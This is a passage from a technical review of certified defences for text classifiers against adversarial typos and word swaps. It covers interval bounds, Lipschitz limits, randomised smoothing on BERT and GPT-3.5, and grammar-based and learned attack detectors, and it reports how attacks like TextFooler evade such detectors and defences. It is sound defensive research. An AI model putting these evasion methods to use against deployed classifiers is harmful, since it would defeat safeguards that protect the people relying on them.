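| | IBP | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
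| AG News, up to 2 typos | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| | IBP | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

With typos in SST, the adversarially trained network's true accuracy was only 25.8%. It appeared slightly better than IBP under HotFlip, but HotFlip had missed harmful typos in about half of all the sentences. For example, HotFlip failed to change the network's prediction for "you've seen them a million times", but changing "seen" to "sern" reversed it.

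IBP training helped much less against synonym swaps on SST, where it beat adversarial training by only two points and lost three points of clean accuracy. Synonym swaps allowed at most 5,136 versions of a sentence, compared with 1.4 million for typos. With fewer versions to search, an attack is less likely to miss a harmful edit, and adversarial training can cover a larger share of them.

### Why the method did not carry over to BERT

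Huang and colleagues used only shallow networks and expected the bounds to loosen as layers were added. Zhao, Ma and colleagues confirmed this in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) when they applied IBP to BERT. The intervals grew exponentially with depth and became too wide for the team to report a certified accuracy. With a shallow CNN, IBP certified 68.6% of IMDB reviews, compared with 74.2% for Jia and colleagues. The result may be lower because Zhao and colleagues did not use a language model to remove unlikely substitutes.

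One solution is to use interval bound propagation (IBP) only in a shallow first stage and certify the deeper classifier by a vote over randomly altered copies. A proof from IBP alone requires giving up most of BERT's depth, and with it some accuracy on clean text.

Certificates also hold only for a list of permitted edits. Zhao and colleagues tested the IBP-trained CNN against attacks that combined synonym swaps with changes the certificates did not cover, such as rewording sentences or adding and deleting words. The network was still fairly robust, with an accuracy of about 67% on IMDB, compared with 74.8% under synonym swaps alone.

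Recurrent networks have not easily avoided the depth problem. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports on IBP training for Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, and several related designs. Standard IBP training certified 47.6% of texts against synonym swaps and had 61.7% clean accuracy, well short of the researchers' targets of 60% and 78%. An ordinary, undefended Mamba model had 50.3% accuracy under their attack, slightly above the 47.6% guaranteed by certification, though a stronger attack might have lowered its accuracy.

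### Certificates from the size of the margin

A Lipschitz certificate avoids tracking an interval for every number. It requires a single limit on how much one edit can move the network's output. Let g(x) be the margin, meaning the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up. The margin is Lipschitz with constant G if

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ G · d(x, x′)

for all texts x and x′, where d measures how far apart they are.

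If d counts edits and G is 1, each edit can move the margin by at most 1. A margin of 2.4 will therefore still be at least 0.4 after any two edits, but three edits could reduce it to −0.6 and change the answer. In general, the prediction is safe for g(x)/G edits, rounded down. With more than two classes, the program repeats the calculation for each rival class and keeps the smallest result.

The designer needs to know the network's Lipschitz constant, and it must be small compared with the margins. Just having a constant is not enough. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of this research, points out that every feed-forward network made of standard layers has one, except networks with attention.

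Text needs a suitable measure of distance too. Two images of the same size can be compared pixel by pixel, but inserting one letter in a text shifts every later character. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), another review, describes how researchers instead use Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. "Powreful" is two edits from "powerful", since swapping two neighbouring letters counts as two replacements.

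### LipsLev

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduced LipsLev, the first method to give such certificates for Levenshtein distance. The method, developed for CNNs that read characters, calculates a constant for each layer and multiplies the constants together.

In the embedding layer, replacing a character changes the input by the distance between two embeddings, while inserting or deleting one changes it by the length of a single embedding. The layer's constant is the largest of these values over the alphabet. In the next layer, each character falls under several overlapping positions of the filter, so that layer's constant is the sum of the sizes of the filter's parts, one for each position. The last layer's constant depends on how differently it weights the two classes.

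If the three constants were 2, 3 and 0.5, one edit could change the margin by up to 3, so a margin of 2.4 would be too small to certify the prediction against even one edit. Dividing the network's output by 3 after training would reduce the constant to 1, but it would also reduce the margin to 0.8, which is still too small. LipsLev therefore divides each layer by its constant throughout training, so the network has to learn large margins while its constants are restricted.

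The researchers tested networks with one convolutional layer on four sets of texts. For a single edit, they could also find the exact worst-case accuracy by trying every possible edited text. Two edits produced too many texts to try, so they used Charmer, the character attack that broke RobEn. They trained three versions of each network, each with a different way of measuring the size of a vector. The table shows the version that certified the most texts at one edit.

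| Texts | Clean accuracy | One edit: exact accuracy | One edit: certified by LipsLev | Two edits: accuracy under Charmer | Two edits: certified by LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 26.11% | 1.83% |
| IMDB | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 59.77% | 5.90% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 79.33% | 75.33% |

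On AG News, LipsLev certified 38.80% of articles against any one edit and 13.93% against any two. For another 23%, no single edit could produce a wrong answer, but LipsLev failed to prove it. The constant describes the most damaging edit possible in any text, and most edits do far less. The Fake-News results are much better, but they come from only 50 articles.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gave tighter bounds in some cases. On IMDB, a version of IBP adapted to insertions and deletions certified 61.5% of reviews against one edit, about twice LipsLev's share. However, it took 138 seconds per review, slightly longer than trying every possible single edit, and it could not handle two edits. LipsLev needs one pass through the network, which took about 0.01 seconds for an AG News article, compared with 29 seconds for trying every possible single edit.

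The AG News figures are far below the 87.1% that Huang and colleagues reported for two typos, but LipsLev's certificates cover a much wider range of edits. Huang and colleagues allowed at most 722 versions of an article with one typo, whereas LipsLev's certificates cover as many as 85,686, including versions with the kinds of edit that got past RobEn, such as digits inside words.

The restriction on the layers also reduces clean accuracy. In a separate test on SST-2, the same kind of network scored 87.2% without the restriction and 66.6% with it, while always giving the more common label would score 55.7%. The unrestricted network had no certified texts, so with this design, getting a guarantee for a small minority of texts meant accepting a much less accurate classifier.

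Longer texts were easier to certify. The AG News articles that LipsLev certified against one edit averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for the others. A one-character edit probably matters less when the rest of the text provides more evidence for the same answer.

### Transformers with enforced limits

LipsLev does not cover transformers, for two main reasons. Transformer tokenizers can turn one changed character into several changed tokens, as happens with "powreful". Standard attention also has no Lipschitz constant, because the effect of a small input change on the products of queries and keys grows without limit as the input values grow.

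Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed the transformer architecture so that they could calculate a limit. They scaled down the attention scores and removed the normalisation layers, which usually keep a network's internal numbers in a stable range. After every training step, they also limited how much each weight matrix could stretch its input.

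The way that transformers combine layers needed a change as well. A block of layers normally adds its output to its input, giving x + block(x). Even if the block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2. After 24 such additions, the limit would be 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues used a weighted average instead:

((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x),

where N is the number of layers. If the block's constant is 1, the average's constant is also at most 1.

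The models had 145 million parameters and were trained to predict the next token in internet text. Accuracy here is the share of tokens predicted correctly.

| Limit on the Lipschitz constant | Accuracy | Tokens of training text |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |
| 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |

With a limit of 10, the model got about half as many tokens right as the baseline. Matching the baseline required letting each weight matrix stretch its input by up to a factor of 16 and training on four times as much text. The stretch factors multiply through the layers to give the limit of 10²⁶⁴. That limit allows a change of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in the input to move the output by 10¹⁶⁴, so it cannot certify any prediction with a realistic margin.

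The model with the enormous limit is probably much less sensitive to edits than the limit allows. In a sample of text, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline. The calculation of the limit assumes that every layer amplifies the same change as much as it can, which may never happen. A better calculation could therefore give a lower limit for the same model.

Small models did better. A transformer with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy with a limit below 2. Newhouse and colleagues also compared two small image classifiers, with limits of 15.2 and 7,618.8, that were both about 45% accurate on clean images. The classifier with the lower limit stayed more accurate as an attack made larger changes to the images. The researchers did not test the language models against edited text, and the limits apply to changes in the numbers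 representing each token, not to the number of typos or synonym substitutions.

Image models without attention have scaled further. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes image classifiers with Lipschitz certificates and up to a billion parameters. The design omits attention because it is hard to bound. Certificates for images usually cover small changes to pixel values, which have no equivalent in text.

### A theory of transformers with a constant of 1

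In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (February 2026), Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb showed that one design for such transformers can represent a broad class of useful functions. The low accuracy at a limit of 10 therefore may not mean that these transformers are too restricted to represent such functions.

Their attention layer moves a token's representation x a short way downhill on a bowl-shaped function. The other tokens determine the shape of the bowl. The update is

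x_new = x − η Σⱼ αⱼAyⱼ,

where the yⱼ are the tokens in the context, A is a matrix learned in training, the αⱼ are attention weights and η is the step size.

Short downhill steps on such a function never move two points further apart. For example, the slope of x² is 2x. With a step size of 0.25, the points 1 and 3 move to 0.5 and 1.5, so the distance between them falls from 2 to 1. With a step size of 1.5, they move to −2 and −6, and the distance grows to 4. Furuya and colleagues limit η to 2 divided by the largest squared length of any Ayⱼ, which guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The network's other layers follow the same principle.

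They then proved that these transformers can approximate any function in a certain class as closely as desired, provided the inputs stay within a bounded region. The functions in this class have a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the token being processed and some fixed finite constant with respect to its context. The result holds for any number of tokens.

This removes one possible objection to Lipschitz transformers, but it doesn't provide a way to train an accurate one. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, possibly a very large one, and the best function for a language task may lie outside the class. The constant of 1 also applies only when the context stays the same. Changing a word changes the context of every other token, and the proven limit on that effect can grow with the network's depth.

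### Growth Bound Matrices: a proven bound and measured accuracy

A single Lipschitz constant treats every input number as if it were the most sensitive one. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, use a table of limits instead, which they call a Growth Bound Matrix. Its entry Mᵢⱼ is an upper limit on how fast output i can change as input j changes. If an edit changes each input j by δⱼ, they prove that output i changes by at most

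Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|.

Suppose the matrix limits the change in an output to 0.5 times the change in one input plus 2 times the change in another. If an edit changes these inputs by 0.4 and 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. Using the larger multiplier for both inputs would raise this limit to 2 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 1.0.

During training, Bouri and Saoud add the sum of the matrix's entries to the error, which encourages the network to be less sensitive. They compared this method with IBP on IMDB, using three attacks that swap words.

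| Network and training | Clean accuracy | PWWS | Genetic attack | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IBP | 81.7% | 75.9% | 76.0% | 75.9% |
| CNN, Growth Bound Matrix | 90.2% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% |
| Two-way LSTM, IBP | 77.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Two-way LSTM, Growth Bound Matrix | 89.6% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |

Clean accuracy was 8.5 points higher than with IBP for the CNN and 12 points higher for the LSTM. Accuracy under attack was also higher in every case, though by less than one point for the CNN under two of the attacks. Training the LSTM took 25 seconds per round instead of nearly five minutes.

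The 84.3% is the LSTM's accuracy under the PSO attack, although Bouri and Saoud call it "certified robust accuracy". The PWWS attack reduced the same LSTM's accuracy to 76.8%. Bouri and Saoud prove the inequality above, which for the LSTM covers only a single step of the network. To certify a review, they would have to carry the limit through every step to the final scores and show that it is smaller than the margin. The table does not report how many reviews would pass that test.

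The difference matters because lower sensitivity can also make harmful edits harder for an attack to find. Bouri and Saoud say that attacks guided by gradients or scores have difficulty finding effective edits against their networks. Such edits may still exist, as they did for the adversarially trained network that appeared three times as robust under HotFlip as it was. Bouri and Saoud's best result may also overstate robustness. Their classifier using BERT had 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 10.3% for ordinary BERT.

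*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) extends the method by also limiting how quickly the sensitivity itself changes. It proves a bound with two parts, one proportional to the size of the edit and the other to the square of that size. It reports an improvement of up to 23.4% in "certified robust accuracy" over earlier methods. Since the 2025 paper used that term for accuracy under attack, the figure is weak evidence that the new method can certify more texts.

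## Classifiers that vote over randomly altered copies

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of a text, alters each at random and has the classifier label every copy. The label with the most votes is the system's answer. This method needs only the classifier's outputs, whereas interval bounds and Lipschitz limits require a network that suits the proof, which rules out most large models.

Suppose an attacker changes one word of a 20-word film review, and each copy keeps only four of the words, chosen at random. Four copies in five leave out the changed word, so the attack has no effect on them. The program doesn't need to know which word the attacker changed. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies the idea to search ranking, adds that when an attack depends on several changed words, few copies contain them all, and a copy with only some of them often doesn't fool the classifier.

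Smoothing makes a system more robust mainly by changing how it uses its model to compute an answer, rather than by changing the model itself. Developers usually also train the classifier on altered texts, because a model trained only on whole sentences may judge fragments badly. Some detectors flag attacks when the classifier's labels for the altered copies disagree, but smoothing needs only the majority label.

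### Counting the copies that an edit can reach

Let a text have h words, k of which stay visible in each copy, and let p be the share of all possible copies that the classifier labels correctly. Now take a version of the text with d changed words and mask the same positions in both. Whenever the mask covers all the changed words, the two copies are identical and get the same label. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, the share of copies that show at least one changed word is

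Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k).

At worst, the edit changes the votes on all of these copies from right to wrong. The correct label still gets at least p − Δ of the votes, so if p − Δ is above one half, no change to d words can change the result of a two-class vote. The numbers below are for 20 words with four visible.

| Words changed | Copies with no changed word | Correct votes needed on the original text |
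|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | More than 70% |
| 2 | 63% | More than 87% |
| 3 | 49% | Even 100% is not enough |

If each copy showed only two words of a review, a unanimous vote could withstand five changed words, but the classifier would have to judge the review from those two words.

In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) introduced a masking method called RanMASK, with a tighter bound. If the classifier already labels a copy wrongly, an edit can't reduce the number of correct votes by changing that copy's label. They therefore multiply Δ by β, the share of correct labels among the copies that leave a changed word unmasked.

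The true β depends on which words the attacker picks. RanMASK uses p instead, which lowers the vote needed against one changed word from 70% to 62.5%. This shortcut can certify a text that is not safe. If the classifier labels 65% of copies correctly, including every copy that shows the word "powerful", changing that word could make it mislabel all of the copies that show it. Those are 20% of the total, so only 45% would remain correct. Under the shortcut, the estimated loss is only 13 points, which leaves 52%, so the program would certify the text.

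### Estimating the vote from a sample

A 20-word text has 4,845 possible copies with four words visible, few enough to try them all. A 200-word text has about 10²⁷ possible copies with 20 words visible. The program therefore classifies a random sample of copies and calculates a cautious lower limit for p.

RanMASK uses 5,000 copies and a confidence level of 95%. At these settings, about 71% of the sampled votes must be correct to conclude that the true share is above 70%. With 100 copies, about 78% must be correct. The procedure also has up to a 5% chance of certifying a text that does not qualify, a risk that interval bounds do not carry. Zhao and colleagues reduced this risk to 0.1% in their experiments, using about 30,000 copies per text. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that certifying an image also typically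 takes tens of thousands of passes through the model.

### Synonyms, replacements and insertions

How a program alters the copies determines which edits the certificate covers. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces every word with a random choice from a list of related words. If "powerful" and "emphatic" have the same list, swapping one for the other does not change the vote.

Where two lists only partly overlap, a swap can change some of the votes. Let q be the smallest share of a word's list that also appears in the list of one of its synonyms. Swapping R words can then move the vote by at most

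1 − q₁q₂…q_R.

If each q is 0.95, three swaps can move the vote by 14 points, but twenty can move it by 64, which is too much to certify any prediction. Ye and colleagues let the attacker swap every word of a long review, so their lists have to overlap almost completely.

With SAFER, BERT had a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB. Ordinary BERT scored 91% on clean reviews and 20.1% under TextFooler. SAFER's result depends on the synonym table. With a larger table, Zhao and colleagues found that it certified only 69.2% of IMDB reviews. They attribute the drop to chains of synonyms that put unrelated words in the same lists, much as "abet" linked "at" and "about" in RobEn. Their own method, CISS, uses a shallow network to turn the text into a list of numbers and adds random noise to those numbers instead of swapping words. It certified 76.5% of the reviews with the same table.

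RanMASK replaces words with the mask symbol used in BERT's original training, so it does not need a synonym table. The certificate covers any replacement of up to d words, including misspellings and synonyms that the defender never listed. It does not cover inserted or deleted words, which shift the position of every later word.

Deleting words from the copies solves that problem, because a copy that loses an inserted word shows no trace of the insertion. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes each word with a fixed probability. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the probability for longer texts. With its main settings for IMDB, the probability is 90% for reviews of up to about 230 words. For longer reviews, it rises so that about 23 words remain on average, so a 460-word review loses about 95% of its words.

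At a deletion rate of 90%, even a unanimous two-class vote can withstand at most six replaced words. At 95%, it can withstand thirteen.

| Method | Change to each copy | Edits covered | Reported certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | Swaps words for related ones | Any number of swaps from a fixed synonym table | 87.35% of IMDB reviews |
| RanMASK | Masks words | Up to d replacements of any kind | Over half of AG News articles at d = 5 |
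| AdaptDel | Deletes words | Up to d insertions, deletions or replacements | An average of 2.86 edits per IMDB review |

These results can't be used to rank the methods, because a certificate against every swap in a table protects against different attacks than one against any three edits. AdaptDel's certificates allow only a few edits, but for at least half of the IMDB reviews, it classified the review correctly and its certificate covered more than 10¹⁴ altered versions.

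### The price in clean accuracy

Hiding more words allows larger certificates but leaves the classifier less evidence. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured both effects with RoBERTa in the journal version of the RanMASK paper. "Words certified" is the number of changed words they report the certificate covers for at least half of the texts.

| Share of words masked | AG News: clean accuracy | AG News: words certified | SST-2: clean accuracy | SST-2: words certified |
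|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | None |

News articles contain many words that indicate their topic, so some usually remain visible after heavy masking. But the sentiment of a short review can depend on a single word such as "powerful", and masking 90% of the words hides that word in most copies.

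The certified numbers appear to be one word too high. With 40% masking, each word is visible in 60% of the copies, so changing one word could affect 60% of the votes, and the bound cannot certify even one changed word. The published procedure raises the number of changed words until the test fails, then returns the number that failed. If the certified numbers are one too high, the headline results of five words on AG News and two on SST-2 should be four and one, before allowing for the shortcut with β.

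SAFER involves a similar choice about the size of its word lists. Increasing them from 20 to 100 words raised a small network's certified accuracy on IMDB from 65.6% to 81.2%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. With lists of 1,000 words, clean accuracy fell to 67.5% and certified accuracy to 65.1%.

AdaptDel's variable rate is meant to improve this trade-off by deleting more only from texts that can tolerate it. The AdaptDel+ variant chooses the rate for each range of text lengths by testing rates on the training data. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then the average number of edits certified, counting misclassified texts as zero. The RanMASK figures cover replacements only.

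| Texts | RoBERTa without voting | RanMASK | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 69.3% | 57.2%, 0.61 | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB film reviews | 93.5% | 86.9%, 2.33 | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 98.0% | 97.7%, 5.09 | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 99.2% | 97.9%, 4.83 | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

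AdaptDel's variable deletion rate gives larger certificates than a fixed rate at about the same clean accuracy. Voting still lowers accuracy by more than 5 points on IMDB and 12 on Yelp. For spam, the loss is under half a point and AdaptDel certifies six edits on average, so the method suits some tasks much better than others.

Deletion also takes less computing time than masking because it shortens the copies, while masking does not. Classifying 5,000 copies of an IMDB review took about 13 seconds with RanMASK, 3 seconds with AdaptDel and 2 seconds with AdaptDel+ on one high-end graphics processor.

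### Votes that hide an attack's progress

Most black-box attacks choose their next edit using small changes in the classifier's scores, and counting votes can hide those changes. If nearly all copies get the same label, a small edit may push every copy closer to the wrong label without changing any votes.

Zeng and colleagues tested how much voting matters by averaging the classifier's raw scores over the copies instead. The table shows BERT's accuracy on AG News under the TextFooler attack, which was 5.6% without a defense.

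| Defence | Votes counted | Scores averaged |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 78.6% | 26.1% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words masked | 68.6% | 13.2% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words masked | 51.9% | 47.3% |

With light masking, most of the apparent robustness came from hiding the classifier's scores from the attack, but with 90% masking the robustness remained even when the attack could see the scores. Because hiding scores can make a classifier seem more robust, Zeng and colleagues recommend averaging scores rather than voting in research tests, although they expect voting to help in deployed systems.

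*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) reports that its randomly masked classifier resisted attacks best when it used a single masked copy of the input, and became more vulnerable with more copies. The answers from a single random copy are erratic, so an attacker can't easily tell whether an edit helped. Using more copies makes the answers steadier, which makes it easier to search for edits that work.

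This complicates the attack tests of AdaptDel, which used 100 votes per query. On 200 IMDB reviews, its accuracy was 48.5% under TextFooler, compared with 10.0% for an adversarially trained classifier. Under two attacks that also insert and delete words, the adversarially trained classifier was 7 points more accurate. Huang and colleagues counted an attack as failed if it ran out of time, which may favour a classifier that needs 100 passes per query.

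### Certifying large language models

Smoothing needs only a model's answers, so developers can apply it to a model they reach through a paid service. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses it on GPT-3.5. A language model first shortens the text to a fixed number of important words. A program then makes 1,000 copies, replacing random words with synonyms, and groups the copies by meaning. GPT-3.5 labels the copies in the largest group, and the majority label becomes the final one.

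One input can therefore take up to 1,000 calls to the model, plus the calls that shorten the text. For the 2,000 test examples in each dataset, that is up to two million calls. CluCERT is still about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, an earlier method in which a language model fills in the masked words.

Filling the gaps, which researchers call denoising, gives the classifier complete sentences to classify. The table shows the average number of changed words that each method certified for GPT-3.5, and clean accuracy in separate tests on Vicuna. GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems.

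| Method | SST-2: words certified | AG News: words certified | GSM8K: words certified | SST-2: clean accuracy | AG News: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 | 84.2% | 82.3% |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 | 90.4% | 84.1% |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 | 91.0% | 84.3% |

Denoising improved clean accuracy by six or seven points on short reviews and by two on news articles. SelfDenoise had already achieved most of that gain, and CluCERT mainly adds speed and larger certificates.

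Those certificates are weaker than they look. They count changed words in the shortened text, but one edit to the full text might change which words the language model keeps. CluCERT also uses p in place of an unknown worst-case factor, as RanMASK does. More fundamentally, the proof assumes that two copies are identical whenever the program has replaced all the changed words. But if the program picks a synonym of the word it finds, different words can lead to different replacements, so the copies may not match.

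For the arithmetic problems, a certificate for one word would mean that the model's answer stays the same when someone changes "48" to "84", but the correct answer usually changes. When it does, either the model would be wrong for at least one version or the certificate does not hold.

*CertMoE* (October 2026) carries masking certificates over to mixture-of-experts models, large language models that send each token through only some of their parts.

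### Certified edits and preserved meaning

A valid certificate can guarantee that the classifier gets an edited review wrong. A masking certificate for one word covers changing "powerful" to "dreadful" as well as to "emphatic", so the classifier keeps the same label even if the change makes a positive review negative. Zeng and colleagues exclude such edits from their definition of an adversarial example, but their calculation still covers them. SAFER avoids most of these cases by limiting the attacker to a synonym table, but its guarantee excludes any word that the table omits.

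Paraphrases cause the opposite problem, because a sentence can keep its meaning while most of its words change. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this when they call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. Singh and colleagues' attack altered a fifth of the words. At that rate, it would change about 46 words in an IMDB review of average length, while AdaptDel's certificates cover about three.

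Zhao and colleagues also tried their combination of synonym swaps and rewording on classifiers that vote. On Yelp reviews with two labels, SAFER had a certified accuracy of 80.6% against swaps alone, but its accuracy under the combined attack was 67.1%. For CISS, the figures were 90.6% and 80.7%. Both classifiers still labeled most of the reworded reviews correctly, but their guarantees did not cover the combined attack.

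## Detecting attacks by grammar and fluency

Smoothing certificates cover only a few changed words, but some attacks change dozens. Making many edits can make an attack easier to detect, because each edit may leave a trace, such as the grammatical error "to describes themselves" in Singh and colleagues' attack. The simplest detectors look for bad grammar or improbable wording.

### Errors left by synonym swaps

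In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two programs that swap in synonyms. They ran LanguageTool, a free grammar checker with thousands of hand-written rules, on each text before and after the attack. It found more errors afterwards in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's, and in 38% overall.

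Some of these are mistakes that people rarely make. The table shows how often LanguageTool found three of them in 3,115 pairs of texts.

| Error | Example after an attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" before a plural | "a grates, lanky flick" | 20 | 294 |
| Wrong verb form after words such as "can't" | "i can't compares" | 25 | 328 |
| Wrong verb form after "to" | "want to knew" | 2 | 123 |

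The first example originally read "a grating, emaciated flick". The attack substituted a related word in the wrong grammatical form. An error that is 15 or 60 times as common in attacked text is a useful warning sign. However, the 38% comes from comparing each text with its original, which a detector in use would not have.

An attacker can also run the grammar checker and discard any edit it flags. Morris and colleagues built this into a stricter version of TextFooler, called TFAdjusted. It allows only very close synonyms, requires the whole sentence to stay similar in meaning, and rejects edits that add an error LanguageTool can find. They set the first two limits by asking people whether edited texts kept their original meaning.

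| Limits on the attack | Long film reviews (IMDB) | Yelp reviews | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| All three strict limits | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Strict, without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| Strict, without the limit on word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

Over five datasets, the strict limits lowered attack success rates against BERT by 71 to 88 percentage points. Most of the successes reported at that time therefore depended on edits that changed the meaning or read badly, and BERT resisted careful synonym swaps better than those reports suggested. The drop does not seem to be due to a poor search. On short reviews, GeneticAttack searched more thoroughly under the same limits, using about 160 times as many queries, and its success rate was only 12.0%.

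The grammar check accounts for about one point of the drop, and the limits on how much the meaning could change account for nearly all the rest. With the grammar check but no limit on word similarity, the attack still succeeded on 53–87% of texts, although many of those texts had probably changed in meaning. A defender who blocked texts with detectable grammar errors would hardly have hindered an attacker who used the same grammar checker.

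### Attacks without errors and reviews full of them

One might expect people to write more grammatical attacks than programs do. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 online workers to change words in film reviews while watching how a RoBERTa classifier responded. The workers had to preserve the meaning and the grammar. The researchers then ran four attack programs on the same 170 reviews and counted errors with LanguageTool.

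| Source of the edits | Attack success rate | Average errors per review | Reviews with more errors than the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.8 | – |
| SememePSO | 100% | 11.0 | 22.4% |
| People | 48.8% | 11.2 | 34.7% |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 11.1 | 37.1% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 11.7 | 56.5% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 15.0 | 92.4% |

About two-thirds of the human-edited reviews had no more errors than the originals. SememePSO, which looks for words that share basic units of meaning, fooled the classifier every time and added errors to the fewest reviews. In a review that called a film one of "the dullest movies", SememePSO changed "dullest" to "deepest" and TextFooler changed it to "neatest". Both versions are grammatical, and the classifier labeled them positive, although readers still rated the full reviews as very negative.

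The untouched reviews averaged almost 11 flagged errors, with a standard deviation of 5.7. The reviews are informal and appear in the dataset in lower case with some punctuation missing, as in "i ve". A detector that sees only the finished text must rely on the total number of errors. If the totals follow a bell curve, a human-attacked review has more errors than a randomly chosen untouched one about 52% of the time. For BAE, which uses BERT to propose the replacement words, the figure is about 69%.

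### What readers notice

Readers can spot oddities that a grammar checker has no rule for. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 adults reviews of up to 50 words, some altered by one of nine word-swapping attacks. When readers saw an altered text beside its original, they reported new grammatical errors in 40.6% of cases. The grammar checker LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of the altered texts.

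Readers who saw one text at a time suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts and 21.4% of the unaltered ones. As detectors, they would miss about two in five attacks and raise a false alarm on about one in five unaltered texts. They also gave 28% of the attacked texts a different sentiment from the original label, compared with 11% of the unaltered texts, so some of the attacks had changed the meaning.

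Readers' suspicion of tampering depended strongly on clarity. They suspected 86.8% of the attacked texts they rated least clear and 25.5% of those they rated clearest. Dyrmishi and colleagues report no positive link between the grammar errors readers perceived and their suspicion.

The figures from Dyrmishi and colleagues may show the opposite, that readers were more suspicious of texts with grammatical errors. Readers suspected 44.6% of the texts for which they answered "yes" to the grammar question and 73.0% of those for which they answered "no". The researchers treat "yes" as meaning that the text contained errors, but the printed form asks, "Does the text respect grammar rules?" If readers were answering that question, "no" meant that the text contained errors.

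This reading would also resolve a contradiction in the results for two attacks. BERT-Attack supposedly had the fewest errors when readers saw its texts alone, but the most new errors when they also saw the originals. CLARE had the reverse pattern. This reading does not affect the 40.6% figure, which comes from a separate question about new errors.

### Training a detector on altered text

A detector can also learn to recognize altered text without a list of grammar rules. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) trained one in two stages in *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*. It first learned to separate ordinary sentences from ones with random edits of the kind an attack makes, then to separate ordinary sentences from successful attacks.

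They also changed the attacks so that the final text had to pass the detector, which made the attacks adaptive. The table shows the results for TextFooler against BERT.

| Texts | Attacks caught | False positive rate | Attack success, no detector | Attack success, must pass detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 80.2% | 3.8% | 80.5% | 35.2% |
| SST-2 | 90.6% | 18.9% | 61.0% | 31.4% |
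| IMDB | 83.6% | 2.6% | 86.6% | 40.4% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 87.6% | 11.0% | 86.5% | 38.3% |

On IMDB, the detector caught 83.6% of attacks that were not designed to evade it. An attack designed to evade it still fooled both the detector and the classifier on 40.4% of reviews. Misspellings were harder to hide, and DeepWordBug's success rate fell from 74–82% to 3–25%.

A learned detector therefore seems a greater obstacle to attacks than LanguageTool, although the two tests began with different limits on the attacks. Wang and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack and dataset, so these figures probably overstate how well a detector would handle an unfamiliar attack.

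### When the error causes the wrong answer

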